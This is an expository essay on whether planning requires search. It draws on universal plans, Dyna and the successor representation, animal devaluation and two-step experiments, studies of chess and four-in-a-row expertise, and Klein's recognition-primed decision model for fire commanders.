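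No solution takes more than 8n³ + 2n actions, or 8,020 for ten statements, so a computer could solve any such puzzle quickly by following a universal plan that was small and quick to consult at each step. Because these puzzles are NP-complete, small universal plans for all of them would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be distinct. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, found a similar limit on policies for problems in which actions have uncertain results.

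The limit disappears if the plan may be large or slow. A large plan can store the best action for every state in a tree that takes little time to consult. A small, slow one can run a complete planner in each state, output the first action of the resulting plan, and discard the rest. To an observer, the two would behave the same, and both are universal plans by Ginsberg's definition, though only the second searches when it acts. Like Bylander's theorem, the limit applies to every mechanism, including search programs.

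Jonsson and colleagues also describe a compact universal plan that works for any problem in which every action can be undone. In each state, an agent following this plan finds out where the available actions lead and picks one of the resulting states at random. It will probably reach the goal eventually, but this may take an exponential number of steps. The agent looks one step ahead and considers alternatives, but few people would say that it plans, because it doesn't compare them.

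### Who did the planning

When an agent follows a sensible course of action without searching, one could conclude that the agent plans anyway, that its designer planned, or that nobody did.

For a robot with one of Schoppers's universal plans, the second verdict fits best, because a planner worked out the responses and the robot uses them. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes the plan as a store of reactions that saves time but uses more space. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) likewise separates plans that cover every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. If the rules change, the robot will keep using the old responses until somebody runs the planner again.

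Agre and Chapman planned only some of Pengi's behaviour. They foresaw the two-cube trick and wired the circuit to perform it, so they planned it in a general way. But they also report that Pengi combined its routines in useful ways they hadn't anticipated. Nobody planned those sequences or the path of Brooks's robot around the chair. A defender of the search requirement can easily accept this, since plenty of useful behaviour in nature is also unplanned.

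The first verdict is more convincing when the agent itself did the earlier work. A chess network trained on the results of someone else's search program resembles the robot with the universal plan, but some agents compute their policies from their own models and keep revising those policies.

### Planning in the background

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define planning broadly enough to include agents that follow a policy worked out in advance from a model. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), planning covers every computation that uses a model of the world to work out a new policy or to make an existing one better. The computation doesn't have to happen when the agent chooses an action, or compare whole sequences of actions.

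Sutton and Barto then distinguish two ways to use a model. In *decision-time planning*, the agent starts computing when it reaches a state and chooses an action for that state, as chess programs do. In *background planning*, the agent uses its model to improve its policy for many states, whether or not it is in one of them, and consults the policy when it has to act. Sutton and Barto recommend background planning when an agent has to respond quickly, and decision-time planning when it has time to compute before acting.

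Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the standard example of background planning. For each state s and action a, it stores a value Q(s, a), an estimate of how much reward will follow. After each real action it goes through one cycle:

1. It observes the reward r and the new state s′.
2. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
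3. It records in its model that a in state s led to r and s′.
4. It picks a state and action from memory at random, asks the model what followed, and updates Q as in step 2. It repeats this a fixed number of times before acting again.

Suppose Dyna is learning the three-block puzzle, with a reward of 1 for finishing the tower, γ set to 0.9, and each update setting a value equal to its target. All values start at zero. Dyna finds the three right moves by chance. The last move, putting A onto B, earns the reward, so its value becomes 1. The first two moves still have a value of zero, because when Dyna made them, neither earned a reward or led to a move with a value above zero.

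Dyna then replays moves from memory. If it picks "B onto C", the model predicts the arrangement in which the best move is worth 1, so "B onto C" gets a value of 0.9. If it then picks "C to the table", that move gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The next time Dyna attempts the puzzle, it can choose the right move at every step by taking the one with the highest value. Without replay, it would have needed two more successful runs to learn the same thing. The order of replay matters because replaying "C to the table" first would have changed nothing.

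In Sutton and Barto's test, a simulated agent had to find its way through a maze with 47 positions. Without replay, it needed about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. With five replayed steps per real step, it needed about five runs, and with 50, about three.

Dyna uses a model and compares the values of actions, and its choices depend on the results. But it simulates scattered single steps rather than sequences that start from the current state, and it finishes simulating before it chooses. It therefore fails the timing condition and, on a strict reading, the simulation condition. Still, it is hard to group with the fixed universal plan, because it can adapt to changes without a designer's help. If a wall appears in the maze, Dyna's model will record it once the agent has run into it, and replay will then update the values of actions at other positions.

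### Storing consequences

In Dyna, a value of 0.81 for "C to the table" reflects the two moves that come after it but does not record what they are. The agent can therefore choose as if it had looked ahead, as long as nothing has changed.

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores more. For each state s, it records how often the agent can expect to visit every other state s′ later on, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that expected number and R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is

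V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

In an example with six rooms, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $1. Ignoring the discount for later visits, the successor representation for room 1 is one visit to room 3 and one to room 5, so room 1 is worth $10. An agent that stores only values has a 10 for room 1, with no record of where that number came from.

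Now somebody swaps the money, and the agent learns this by starting in rooms 3 and 4, without returning to rooms 1 and 2. The agent with stored values still prefers room 1. The successor representation gives the right answer at once, because it multiplies the same expected visits by the new rewards.

If the doors change instead, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, the successor representation fails too, because its entry for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5. An agent that follows its model from room 1 to room 3 to room 6 will see that room 1 is now worth only $1.

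| What the agent uses | Money swapped | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Wrong | Wrong |
| Successor representation | Right | Wrong |
| Simulation at decision time | Right | Right |
| Stored values with enough replay, as in Dyna | Right | Right |

An agent with a successor representation chooses by using stored predictions of what will follow from entering room 1, without stepping through the rooms at that moment. It looks ahead only in the sense that it consults predictions it has already learned. The last two rows of the table show why behaviour alone is a poor guide to when an agent does its planning computation, since an agent that replays enough during a break makes the same choices as one that simulates on the spot.

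### Devaluation in rats

Psychologists have used changes of this kind to find out what guides an animal's choices. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind for free. They then made one of the foods unpleasant by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others the free food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

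The rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed the lever less than the others. They must have connected the lever with a particular food and the food with its new value. They couldn't have learned to press less from the lever itself, because they had never pressed it and received a food they disliked. A general effect of illness can't explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill.

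Adams found in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 food pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing as before. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. This effect of practice is harder to show in people, and De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

Devaluation experiments mainly show that a choice depends on the present value of its expected outcome. This requires a stored link from lever to food but no search through sequences, and an agent using a successor representation would pass the test. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rat considers and compares alternatives, because the rat only has to press less. Nor does it show when the rat evaluates pressing, since the rat may have lowered the value of pressing while it felt ill rather than when it saw the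 lever.

### The two-step task

In 2011, Daw and colleagues designed a task for people that repeats the test on every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, left and right. Left usually leads to a pink screen and right to a blue one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. Each screen offers two more options, which may pay out money. Their chances of paying drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

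Trials in which an unusual transition leads to a reward are revealing. Suppose the best option on the pink screen seems to give a reward 60% of the time and the best on the blue screen 40%. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and right is worth 0.46. A participant chooses left, lands on blue by chance, and wins, which raises the estimate for blue to 70%. Left is now worth 0.63 and right 0.67. A participant who uses the transition probabilities should switch to right, because it is the better way to reach blue, while one who just repeats what worked will choose left again.

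The 17 participants, who each made 201 choices of this kind, used both methods. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but less often when the reward had followed an unusual transition. In the statistical model that fitted best, the median weight was 0.39 for values calculated from the transition probabilities and 0.61 for values learned directly from reward.

This is evidence of simulation in a loose sense, because the participants' choices took account of where each option was likely to lead, but it is little evidence about the other parts. A successor representation would produce the same switch, because only the rewards change, not the transition probabilities. The participants might also have updated both options when the money appeared, which would leave nothing to calculate on the next trial. Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that even a simple habit can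 produce the same pattern if it depends on where the last reward was, such as "after winning on blue, choose right".

### Changing the rewards or the route

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) distinguished the successor representation from simulation by using both changes from the six-room example. Their participants first learned two chains of three states that ended in different rewards. The researchers then swapped the rewards in one condition and the connections between the middle and final states in another. Participants learned about the change by starting from the middle states, then judged which of the original starting states was better.

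An agent that simulates at decision time should adapt equally well whether the rewards or the connections between states change, and one that relies only on stored values should fail to adapt to either change. In the first experiment, with 58 people, participants revised their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the connections did. A second experiment, in which 88 people made choices along the way, gave the same result. An agent that uses a successor representation should show this pattern.

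But a pure successor representation would not adjust to the new connections, and the participants adjusted somewhat. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some use of a model. Of the three experiments, this is the most direct test of simulation, because nobody can choose correctly after the connections change without working out the consequences again. It doesn't show that any participant compared two simulated sequences, because someone who traced only the first chain and found the small reward at its end could have chosen the other by elimination.

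It also doesn't show when the participants did this work. Gershman, Markman and Otto studied this timing in four experiments in 2014, in which some participants had to do a demanding second task. The results fitted an arrangement like Dyna's, in which people use a model between choices to retrain the stored values they later act on. In a brain-imaging study from 2018, Momennejad and colleagues found that participants whose brain activity showed more signs of replaying earlier states during rest were better at revising their choices afterwards. If those participants were planning, they did at least part of it before they had a choice to make.

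## Recognition and lookahead in chess and similar games

The two-step task rewards looking only one or two steps ahead. Chess players can look much further, and since the 1940s psychologists have tried to find out how far they look and whether this explains expert skill. Experts may search deeper than weaker players, or they may recognise what matters in a position and see good moves at once. If their skill comes mainly from recognition, then under the search requirement, expert chess, a standard example of planning, involves less planning than people tend to assume.

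### De Groot's study

In a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including six world-class grandmasters, to choose a move in a set position while thinking aloud. He could use the records to count the positions each player mentioned and see how far ahead each line went.

The grandmasters chose better moves than the strong amateurs and decided sooner, though they considered about as many positions and looked about as far ahead. The two groups differed most in how quickly they grasped a position. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

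The study was small and mostly compared grandmasters with people who already played well. It could easily have missed differences that a wider range of players would have shown.

### Chunks and templates

De Groot also found that strong players could reproduce a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon, who also helped formulate the heuristic search hypothesis, studied how. They had players reconstruct a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, or copy one that stayed in view. The master placed pieces in larger groups than the weaker players did. Everybody did worse on scrambled positions, and later work found that skill gave only a small advantage with these.

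Chase and Simon proposed that experts have learned a huge number of *chunks*, or familiar groups of pieces (the 50,000 patterns in Newell and Simon's lecture are an estimate of this kind). Short-term memory holds about seven chunks, so a beginner can remember about seven pieces, while a master whose chunks have four pieces each can remember most of the board. Chunks also help players choose a move, because many are associated with a plausible one.

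According to this *chunking theory*, players keep recognizing patterns as they look ahead. Each imagined move leads to a position with new patterns, which suggest the next moves to consider.

Gobet and Simon (1998) concede in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that the 1973 version had two weaknesses. It assumed that storing a chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, which is too slow to explain how well players remember a position after an interruption. Its chunks, at six or seven pieces at most, were also too small to carry much meaning. They were small partly because players in the experiment used a real chess set and could pick up only a handful of pieces at a time. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer for *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces.

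They therefore revised the theory into *template theory*, in which chunks that come up often develop into *templates*. A template has a fixed core and slots that a player can quickly fill with details that vary, such as the location of a particular piece. It can also hold typical plans, a judgement of who stands better, and links to other templates. For example, a template for a position from a certain opening may be linked to one for the kind of endgame that often follows.

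Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) describes how such links let players search among templates as well as moves. A player can think "this opening tends to lead to that endgame" without working through the moves in between. This form of lookahead resembles the successor representation, which also predicts later states without stepping through the earlier ones.

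### Holding's case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that chunking theory overstated the role of recognition. In a 1985 book and a 1992 paper, he proposed that chess skill consists of search, evaluation and general knowledge, a theory he called SEEK. He argued that most of the chunks Chase and Simon had found were made up of pawns, which suggest few moves. He also argued that recognition could explain only which first moves a player considers, and that strong players do search deeper than weak ones.

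Holding's best evidence came from an experiment with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They gave players random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players did, but they searched them more effectively for a good move. Their advantage therefore didn't seem to depend on recognising the position.

Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test on the starting position shows nothing about the patterns a player recognises later, in the positions that come up during lookahead. They also defended the importance of pawn structures, which players often comment on as they think because these show where other pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn. Finally, they objected that SEEK does not explain how masters know which few lines to search.

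This last objection is good, since a player who looks at 50 positions out of millions must have a way of picking them. But the reply about random positions makes chunking theory harder to test, because if recognition operates at every step of the search, the theory's supporters can credit recognition with any success that search achieves.

### How far strong players look

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated part of de Groot's study with 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes to find White's best move in one of de Groot's positions. He divided them into four groups of 12 by Elo rating, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

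| Group | Elo rating | Positions considered | Mean depth (plies) | Different first moves | Minutes before searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The masters looked about two plies further ahead on average than the Class B players, as Holding would expect. They also considered fewer first moves than the Class A players and returned to the same move more often, as the recognition theories predict. The differences in the number of positions mentioned were not statistically reliable because players varied so much. One Class A player mentioned four positions, and one master mentioned 177.

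The difference in depth is small for such a large difference in skill. Average depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, close to the rise of about 0.5 that Neil Charness found in 1981. At those rates, a player has to gain between 330 and 400 points to see one ply further.

Gobet also tested whether search explained who found good moves. A player's rating accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched. So something other than the amount of search was helping the stronger players. Gobet thinks recognition was probably part of it, but the experiment didn't measure recognition directly.

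In some studies the best players search less than those just below them. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes on tactical positions. Masters with ratings around 2200 searched 52 positions at an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster searched 23 positions at a depth of 3.6. Gobet suggests that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, and this makes their search faster and deeper. Later they learn to judge more positions at sight, so they can stop searching sooner.

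But the positions in these studies may have been too easy. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players much more complex ones and found large differences in depth, speed and the number of positions searched. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. When the same players had to choose moves within ten seconds, they behaved as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts can use either search or recognition, and adapt to the task.

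This result changes how we should read de Groot's. A grandmaster who looks at 50 positions may be able to look at several hundred, and may have stopped because the answer was already clear. *Expertise in complex decision making*, a later study by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and all the players searched much faster than those in earlier studies, but the results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions on the easier kind of problem.

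A common weakness of think-aloud studies is that they count only what players say. Gobet notes that a player can run through several plies of a well-practised sequence of moves without much conscious search. The player might then report a single idea after following a long line.

### Taking away thinking time

Limiting players' time for lookahead is another way to measure its importance. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several members of a national team at once. With six opponents, he had roughly a sixth as much time for each move as they did. He still played only slightly below his normal tournament strength. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than "planning by looking ahead".

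Gobet later added four more matches, which gave a median performance of 2682 Elo. The six grandmasters in de Groot's study reached estimated ratings between 2560 and 2690 in their best years, so Kasparov played like a world-class grandmaster while dividing his attention among four to eight boards. However, his results varied a good deal, with the middle half spread over about 200 points. He also still had some time for lookahead, though less than usual.

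Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) thought this kind of evidence understated the importance of search. They used games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played rapid games, averaging less than 30 seconds per move, and blindfold games at about the same speed, in which they had to remember the current position without seeing it. Chabris and Hearst compared these with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A chess program checked every move, and a move usually counted as a blunder if the program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move.

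The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The difference between slow and rapid games was statistically significant, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not. Chabris and Hearst called the effect of speed substantial and took it as evidence that lookahead matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed.

Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Thinking time had fallen to less than a sixth of its previous level, but blunders had gone up by only 36.5%. He argued that such a large cut should have increased blunders more if search were the key to chess skill. He also pointed out that nobody had predicted how large the effect should be, or measured how often weaker players blunder.

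But Gobet's inference holds only if each extra minute of search prevents about as many blunders as the last. The first few seconds may prevent far more than the rest, since a quick look at the opponent's best reply could catch most serious mistakes. Gobet also notes that top players lose more games through small errors than through blunders, and that the program detected only gross errors. Rapid play may therefore have hurt the grandmasters more than the blunder count suggests. The Monaco games show that grandmasters play very well with little lookahead and somewhat better with more, as both sides had expected.

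### A simpler game with a precise model

Chess is hard to study partly because nobody has a good step-by-step model of how a person chooses a move. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues built such a model for four-in-a-row, a simpler game that Chen and colleagues later gave to language models. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players can't work through them all, but the rules take only a minute to learn.

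The model combines recognition with search. To judge a position, it counts five features for each player: pieces near the centre, adjacent pairs, separated pairs, threes and completed fours. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ, and the value of a position s is

V(s) = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(s, self) − Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(s, opponent)

where φᵢ is how strongly the feature is present for that player. The model then builds a search tree:

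1. It works out the positions that its possible moves lead to and values each of them.
2. It drops any move whose value is too far below the best.
3. It follows the line that looks best for both players so far and considers the next moves at the end of it.
4. It carries the new values back up the tree, assuming that each player will pick the move that is best for them.
5. It either stops, with a fixed probability, or returns to step 3.

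For example, suppose Black has two promising moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model looks further into the first and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move's value drops to 0.3. The second move is now better, so the model explores it next.

To make human-like mistakes, the model adds random noise to its values and overlooks some features. If it overlooks three pieces that are about to become four in a row, it may miss a win.

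The researchers fitted the model to games between 40 people, played without a time limit. It predicted 41% of their moves in games it had not been fitted to, far more than random guessing would. They compared it with 22 alternatives, including one that simply chooses the best position one move ahead. They found that predicting people's choices required the features, the tree search and the lapses of attention.

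The model also predicted behavior it had not been fitted to. When its search took longer, people tended to take longer too, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, ten players tended to look at the squares the model visited in its search, with a correlation of 0.54. Lines of up to seven moves in the model's tree contributed to this match. Thirty people who knew the game also watched short sequences of moves and guessed whether people or the model had played them. They were right only 55% of the time.

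This is good evidence that people search when they play four-in-a-row, but the correlations are far from perfect, and several search methods might fit about as well. The researchers present their model as a simple representative of a family of models.

#### Depth and skill

In the fitted model, people looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, which is more than the players reported or earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that only the first few moves amount to a concrete plan, because the noise in the model adds up along each line. The estimate also depends on when the model stops searching. The basic version stops at random, often after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives a lower depth.

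Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and subtracted 6.6 because the players' feature weights had become slightly worse. These add up to about 75 points, which is less than the whole gain. The margins of error, 11 points for planning and 12 for attention, are too large to tell which contributed more.

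Depth rose by about one move over the five sessions, even though people played faster by the end. Depth and attention changed in the same way among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who had each played at least 100 games. These users started with worse feature weights than the laboratory players, and their weights did improve.

At least half of the gain in the laboratory therefore came from noticing what was already on the board, or from causes the breakdown leaves out. Better recognition may also explain some of the extra search depth. In a memory test, experienced players were better than newcomers at reconstructing the features that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who see these features more clearly can judge more positions per second, and so search deeper in the same time.

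A supporter of recognition could even argue that part of the extra depth isn't real. If practised players learn a pattern that the model lacks, such as an arrangement that wins in three moves, they could recognise a move on sight that the model can explain only by a deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues admit that they can't completely rule out extra features, but they also found the increase in depth in the other versions of the model they tried.

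#### More depth without more strength

The researchers also gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. People looked about 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but they played no better.

According to the model, people overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. It isn't clear why more time would make people less attentive, and the researchers came to this explanation after seeing the result. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that looking further ahead doesn't guarantee better moves. A player who searches deeply but misses a line of three will choose badly because the search starts from a faulty view of the board.

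Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe van Opheusden and colleagues' work as a contribution to an important debate and accept that players of this "relatively simple board game" search deeper as they improve. The game is simple enough that five features describe most of what a player needs to see. But chess and Go have many patterns that people learn only through long experience or teaching, so van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts in those games to rely more on specialised knowledge.

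### Recognition proposes and lookahead checks

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that experts use both recognition and lookahead. A player recognizes a few moves to consider, looks ahead to see where they lead, and uses recognition again to judge the resulting positions and decide when to stop. The deepest line in Gobet's Swiss study, at 23 plies, came from a Class A player, not a master. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so kept going until he reached a very simple endgame.

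In Gobet's computer model, based on template theory, recognition supplies most of the moves that lookahead examines. When the model has 150,000 chunks, a setting meant to approximate a grandmaster, 62% of the moves come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These percentages come from the model, not from measurements of grandmasters, but they show how much a search can rely on recognition.

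The evidence therefore concerns how much players rely on recognition and how much on search, which varies by position. In their review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games that used a chess program to estimate how much a player would gain by searching in each position. Players spent longer on positions where search would help more, and this tendency was greater in stronger players. The review also mentions a proposal that players progress from novice to expert through better search, and from expert to grandmaster through better recognition.

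These studies can't show that planning requires search, because the researchers mostly define planning as lookahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues measure "planning depth" by the length of the best line in the search tree, so a player who didn't look ahead couldn't count as planning. Gobet and Simon likewise used "planning" to mean lookahead, which they thought mattered less to Kasparov's skill than recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as mental simulation, but allow that some tasks may need planning without tree search.

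### Moves played at sight

If planning requires search, then an expert who plays a good move without looking ahead at all did not plan it. How odd this sounds depends on how the expert came up with the move.

Players make many of their opening moves from memory. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) measured how long players kept to known sequences in 76,562 games. They estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, though this figure depends on assumptions about how many alternatives a player has to know at each point. They call this knowledge "compiled search" because it condenses decades of analysis by other people. A master who plays the tenth move of a memorised opening is like a robot with a universal plan. Someone who thinks planning requires explicit search can easily accept that other people planned the move and the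 player did not.

In the middle of a game, a master may see a suitable move in a position that nobody has analysed. Suppose the opponent has an isolated pawn, and the master immediately puts a knight in front of it, knowing that the knight will stop the pawn from advancing and that other pieces can then attack it. The master could name the next few steps if asked, but hasn't imagined any particular reply or compared this plan with another.

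A defender can say that this player has a plan but did no planning, since the plan came from memory along with the pattern. That answer is consistent and fits the block-puzzle retriever well enough. It fits this player less well, because the stored idea is general and the player has to work out which squares and pieces it applies to in the new position. Case-based planners do something similar when they adapt an old plan.

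A sensible sequence of moves doesn't show that the player planned it. Pengi's kicks also formed a sensible sequence, although each was a response to the current situation. A chess player who responds to familiar patterns one move at a time could also appear to be following a plan. To find out, an observer could change something outside the pattern, for example by moving a piece on the far side of the board so that the knight move becomes a mistake. A player who notices the problem has worked out something about the move's consequences, while one who plays the move anyway was acting on the pattern alone.

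Recognition can fail when a position is unfamiliar. Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that players did worse on positions from openings they didn't play, by the equivalent of about 200 rating points, so a grandmaster performed like a master. These players could still search, but searching didn't make up for the knowledge they lacked.

The hardest case for the claim that planning requires search is a player who looks ahead along only one line. Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, a short, unusual one and a longer, familiar one. They usually chose the longer one. A master who recognises the familiar mate and works through it mentally before playing it has predicted a sequence of moves and checked that it reaches the goal. But if the shorter mate never came to mind, the master had no alternative to compare it with. It would be strange to deny that this player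 planned the checkmate, or to say that the same moves would have been a plan only if the player had also noticed and rejected a second mate.

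## Expert decisions made without comparing options

A chess player who works through one familiar checkmate and then plays it has looked ahead without considering an alternative. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced fire commanders sometimes decide this way, but more often act without looking ahead at all. In 1985 he and his colleagues proposed the *recognition-primed decision model* to explain how they decide. The model's most important claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible action first.

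### Three ways to reach a decision

The model has three variants. In the simplest, a commander recognises a situation as typical and does what usually works. The USDA Forest Service explains that a commander who recognises a situation also knows what to expect, which cues matter and which goals make sense. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a house fire in which the commander sent a crew inside to spray the base of the fire. He never thought of spraying it through the back windows, which might have been faster but would have driven the fire further into the house.

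In the second variant, the commander first has to work out what is going on. One commander at a plastics factory aimed his hoses at the source of some smoke. If the water had been reaching the base of the fire, the smoke should have turned white within a minute. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside. When his crew reported that part of the roof felt spongy, he went up to check, ordered everyone off, and decided that the fire was probably right beneath them.

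In the third variant, the commander has an action in mind but isn't sure it will work, so he imagines carrying it out. He then goes ahead, adjusts it, or drops it and tries another. One commander did this when a woman jumped from a highway overpass and ended up hanging face down, barely conscious, on the supports of a road sign. Two firefighters were holding her arms and legs, and he had to find a way to secure her.

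1. He thought of a harness that rescuers normally use, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back, so he dropped the idea.
2. He thought of a rescue strap, but this also fastens from the front and had the same problems.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to explain to the crew.
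4. He remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so he called for it.

All this took less than a minute, and he never compared any of these options with another. When he imagined the rescue, he didn't foresee that the woman would slip out of the belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. A crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

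### The interviews with fire commanders

Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked, at each decision point, what the officer had known, what else he could have done, and why he had acted as he did.

The researchers expected the commanders to be too rushed to weigh many options, and guessed that they would compare just two. But the commanders compared options at only 18 of the 156 decision points, just under 12%. At 127 they recognised the situation and did what it called for, and at the other 11 they had to invent a response. They made about 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

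Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire, which burned for a week at an oil pumping station and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The chiefs argued over what to do until they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and immediately saw what was needed. This fits Newell and Simon's view that people have to search when their knowledge runs out.

The 12% figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on a broad definition of a decision point. Klein and colleagues counted one wherever the commander could have done something else, even if no alternative had occurred to him. When a commander couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. Under a stricter definition, there would have been fewer decision points, and commanders would have compared options at a larger share of them.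 The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way.

A more basic objection is that people may not remember a comparison that took half a second, or may never have been aware of it. Eleven of the incidents happened more than three years before the interview. One officer was spraying a fire at the back of a house when he suddenly ordered his crew out. The floor collapsed shortly afterwards, and the main fire turned out to be in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense", but the researchers inferred he had noticed that the room was too hot and too quiet for the fire he thought he was fighting. If he couldn't say what prompted his decision, his account isn't enough to show that he didn't compare options.

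The interviewers looked first for signs of deliberation, and the officers insisted that they had not considered the alternatives put to them. This is fairly good evidence that the officers rarely compared options consciously. But Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm support for the model.

### How good is the first idea?

Acting on the first idea works only if that idea is usually good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995) by asking players to think aloud while choosing a move. The first moves they considered were much better than randomly chosen legal moves.

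In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) ran a similar test with handball players. They stopped a video of an attack and asked each player to name the first action that came to mind, then any others, and finally the best one. The players' first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and those who listed more options tended to make worse final choices. In a later study of 54 handball players, *When to blink and when to think*, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the most intuitive players, so this doesn't show that a weaker player would improve by thinking less.

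First ideas seem to be less reliable below expert level. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave 92 chess players 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to list others, and four minutes to choose the best. The players kept their first move only 37% of the time, and their first moves were not reliably better than their later ones. But in a 2022 study that used the same positions and included grandmasters, the quality of moves fell from the first to the third.

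Even experts can improve on their first idea. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (average rating 1836) chose better moves than they had first mentioned. The gain was largest in difficult positions.

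| Players | Kept their first move in easy positions | Kept it in difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker | 50% | 25% |

The first move a player mentions may not be pure intuition either. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intuition in chess* that players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move.

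Vidulich and Tsang also compared the moves of 20 grandmasters in slow games (about three minutes per move) and blitz games (about 7.5 seconds per move). The grandmasters' mistakes lost them an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the blitz games. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that Klein puts too much weight on intuition.

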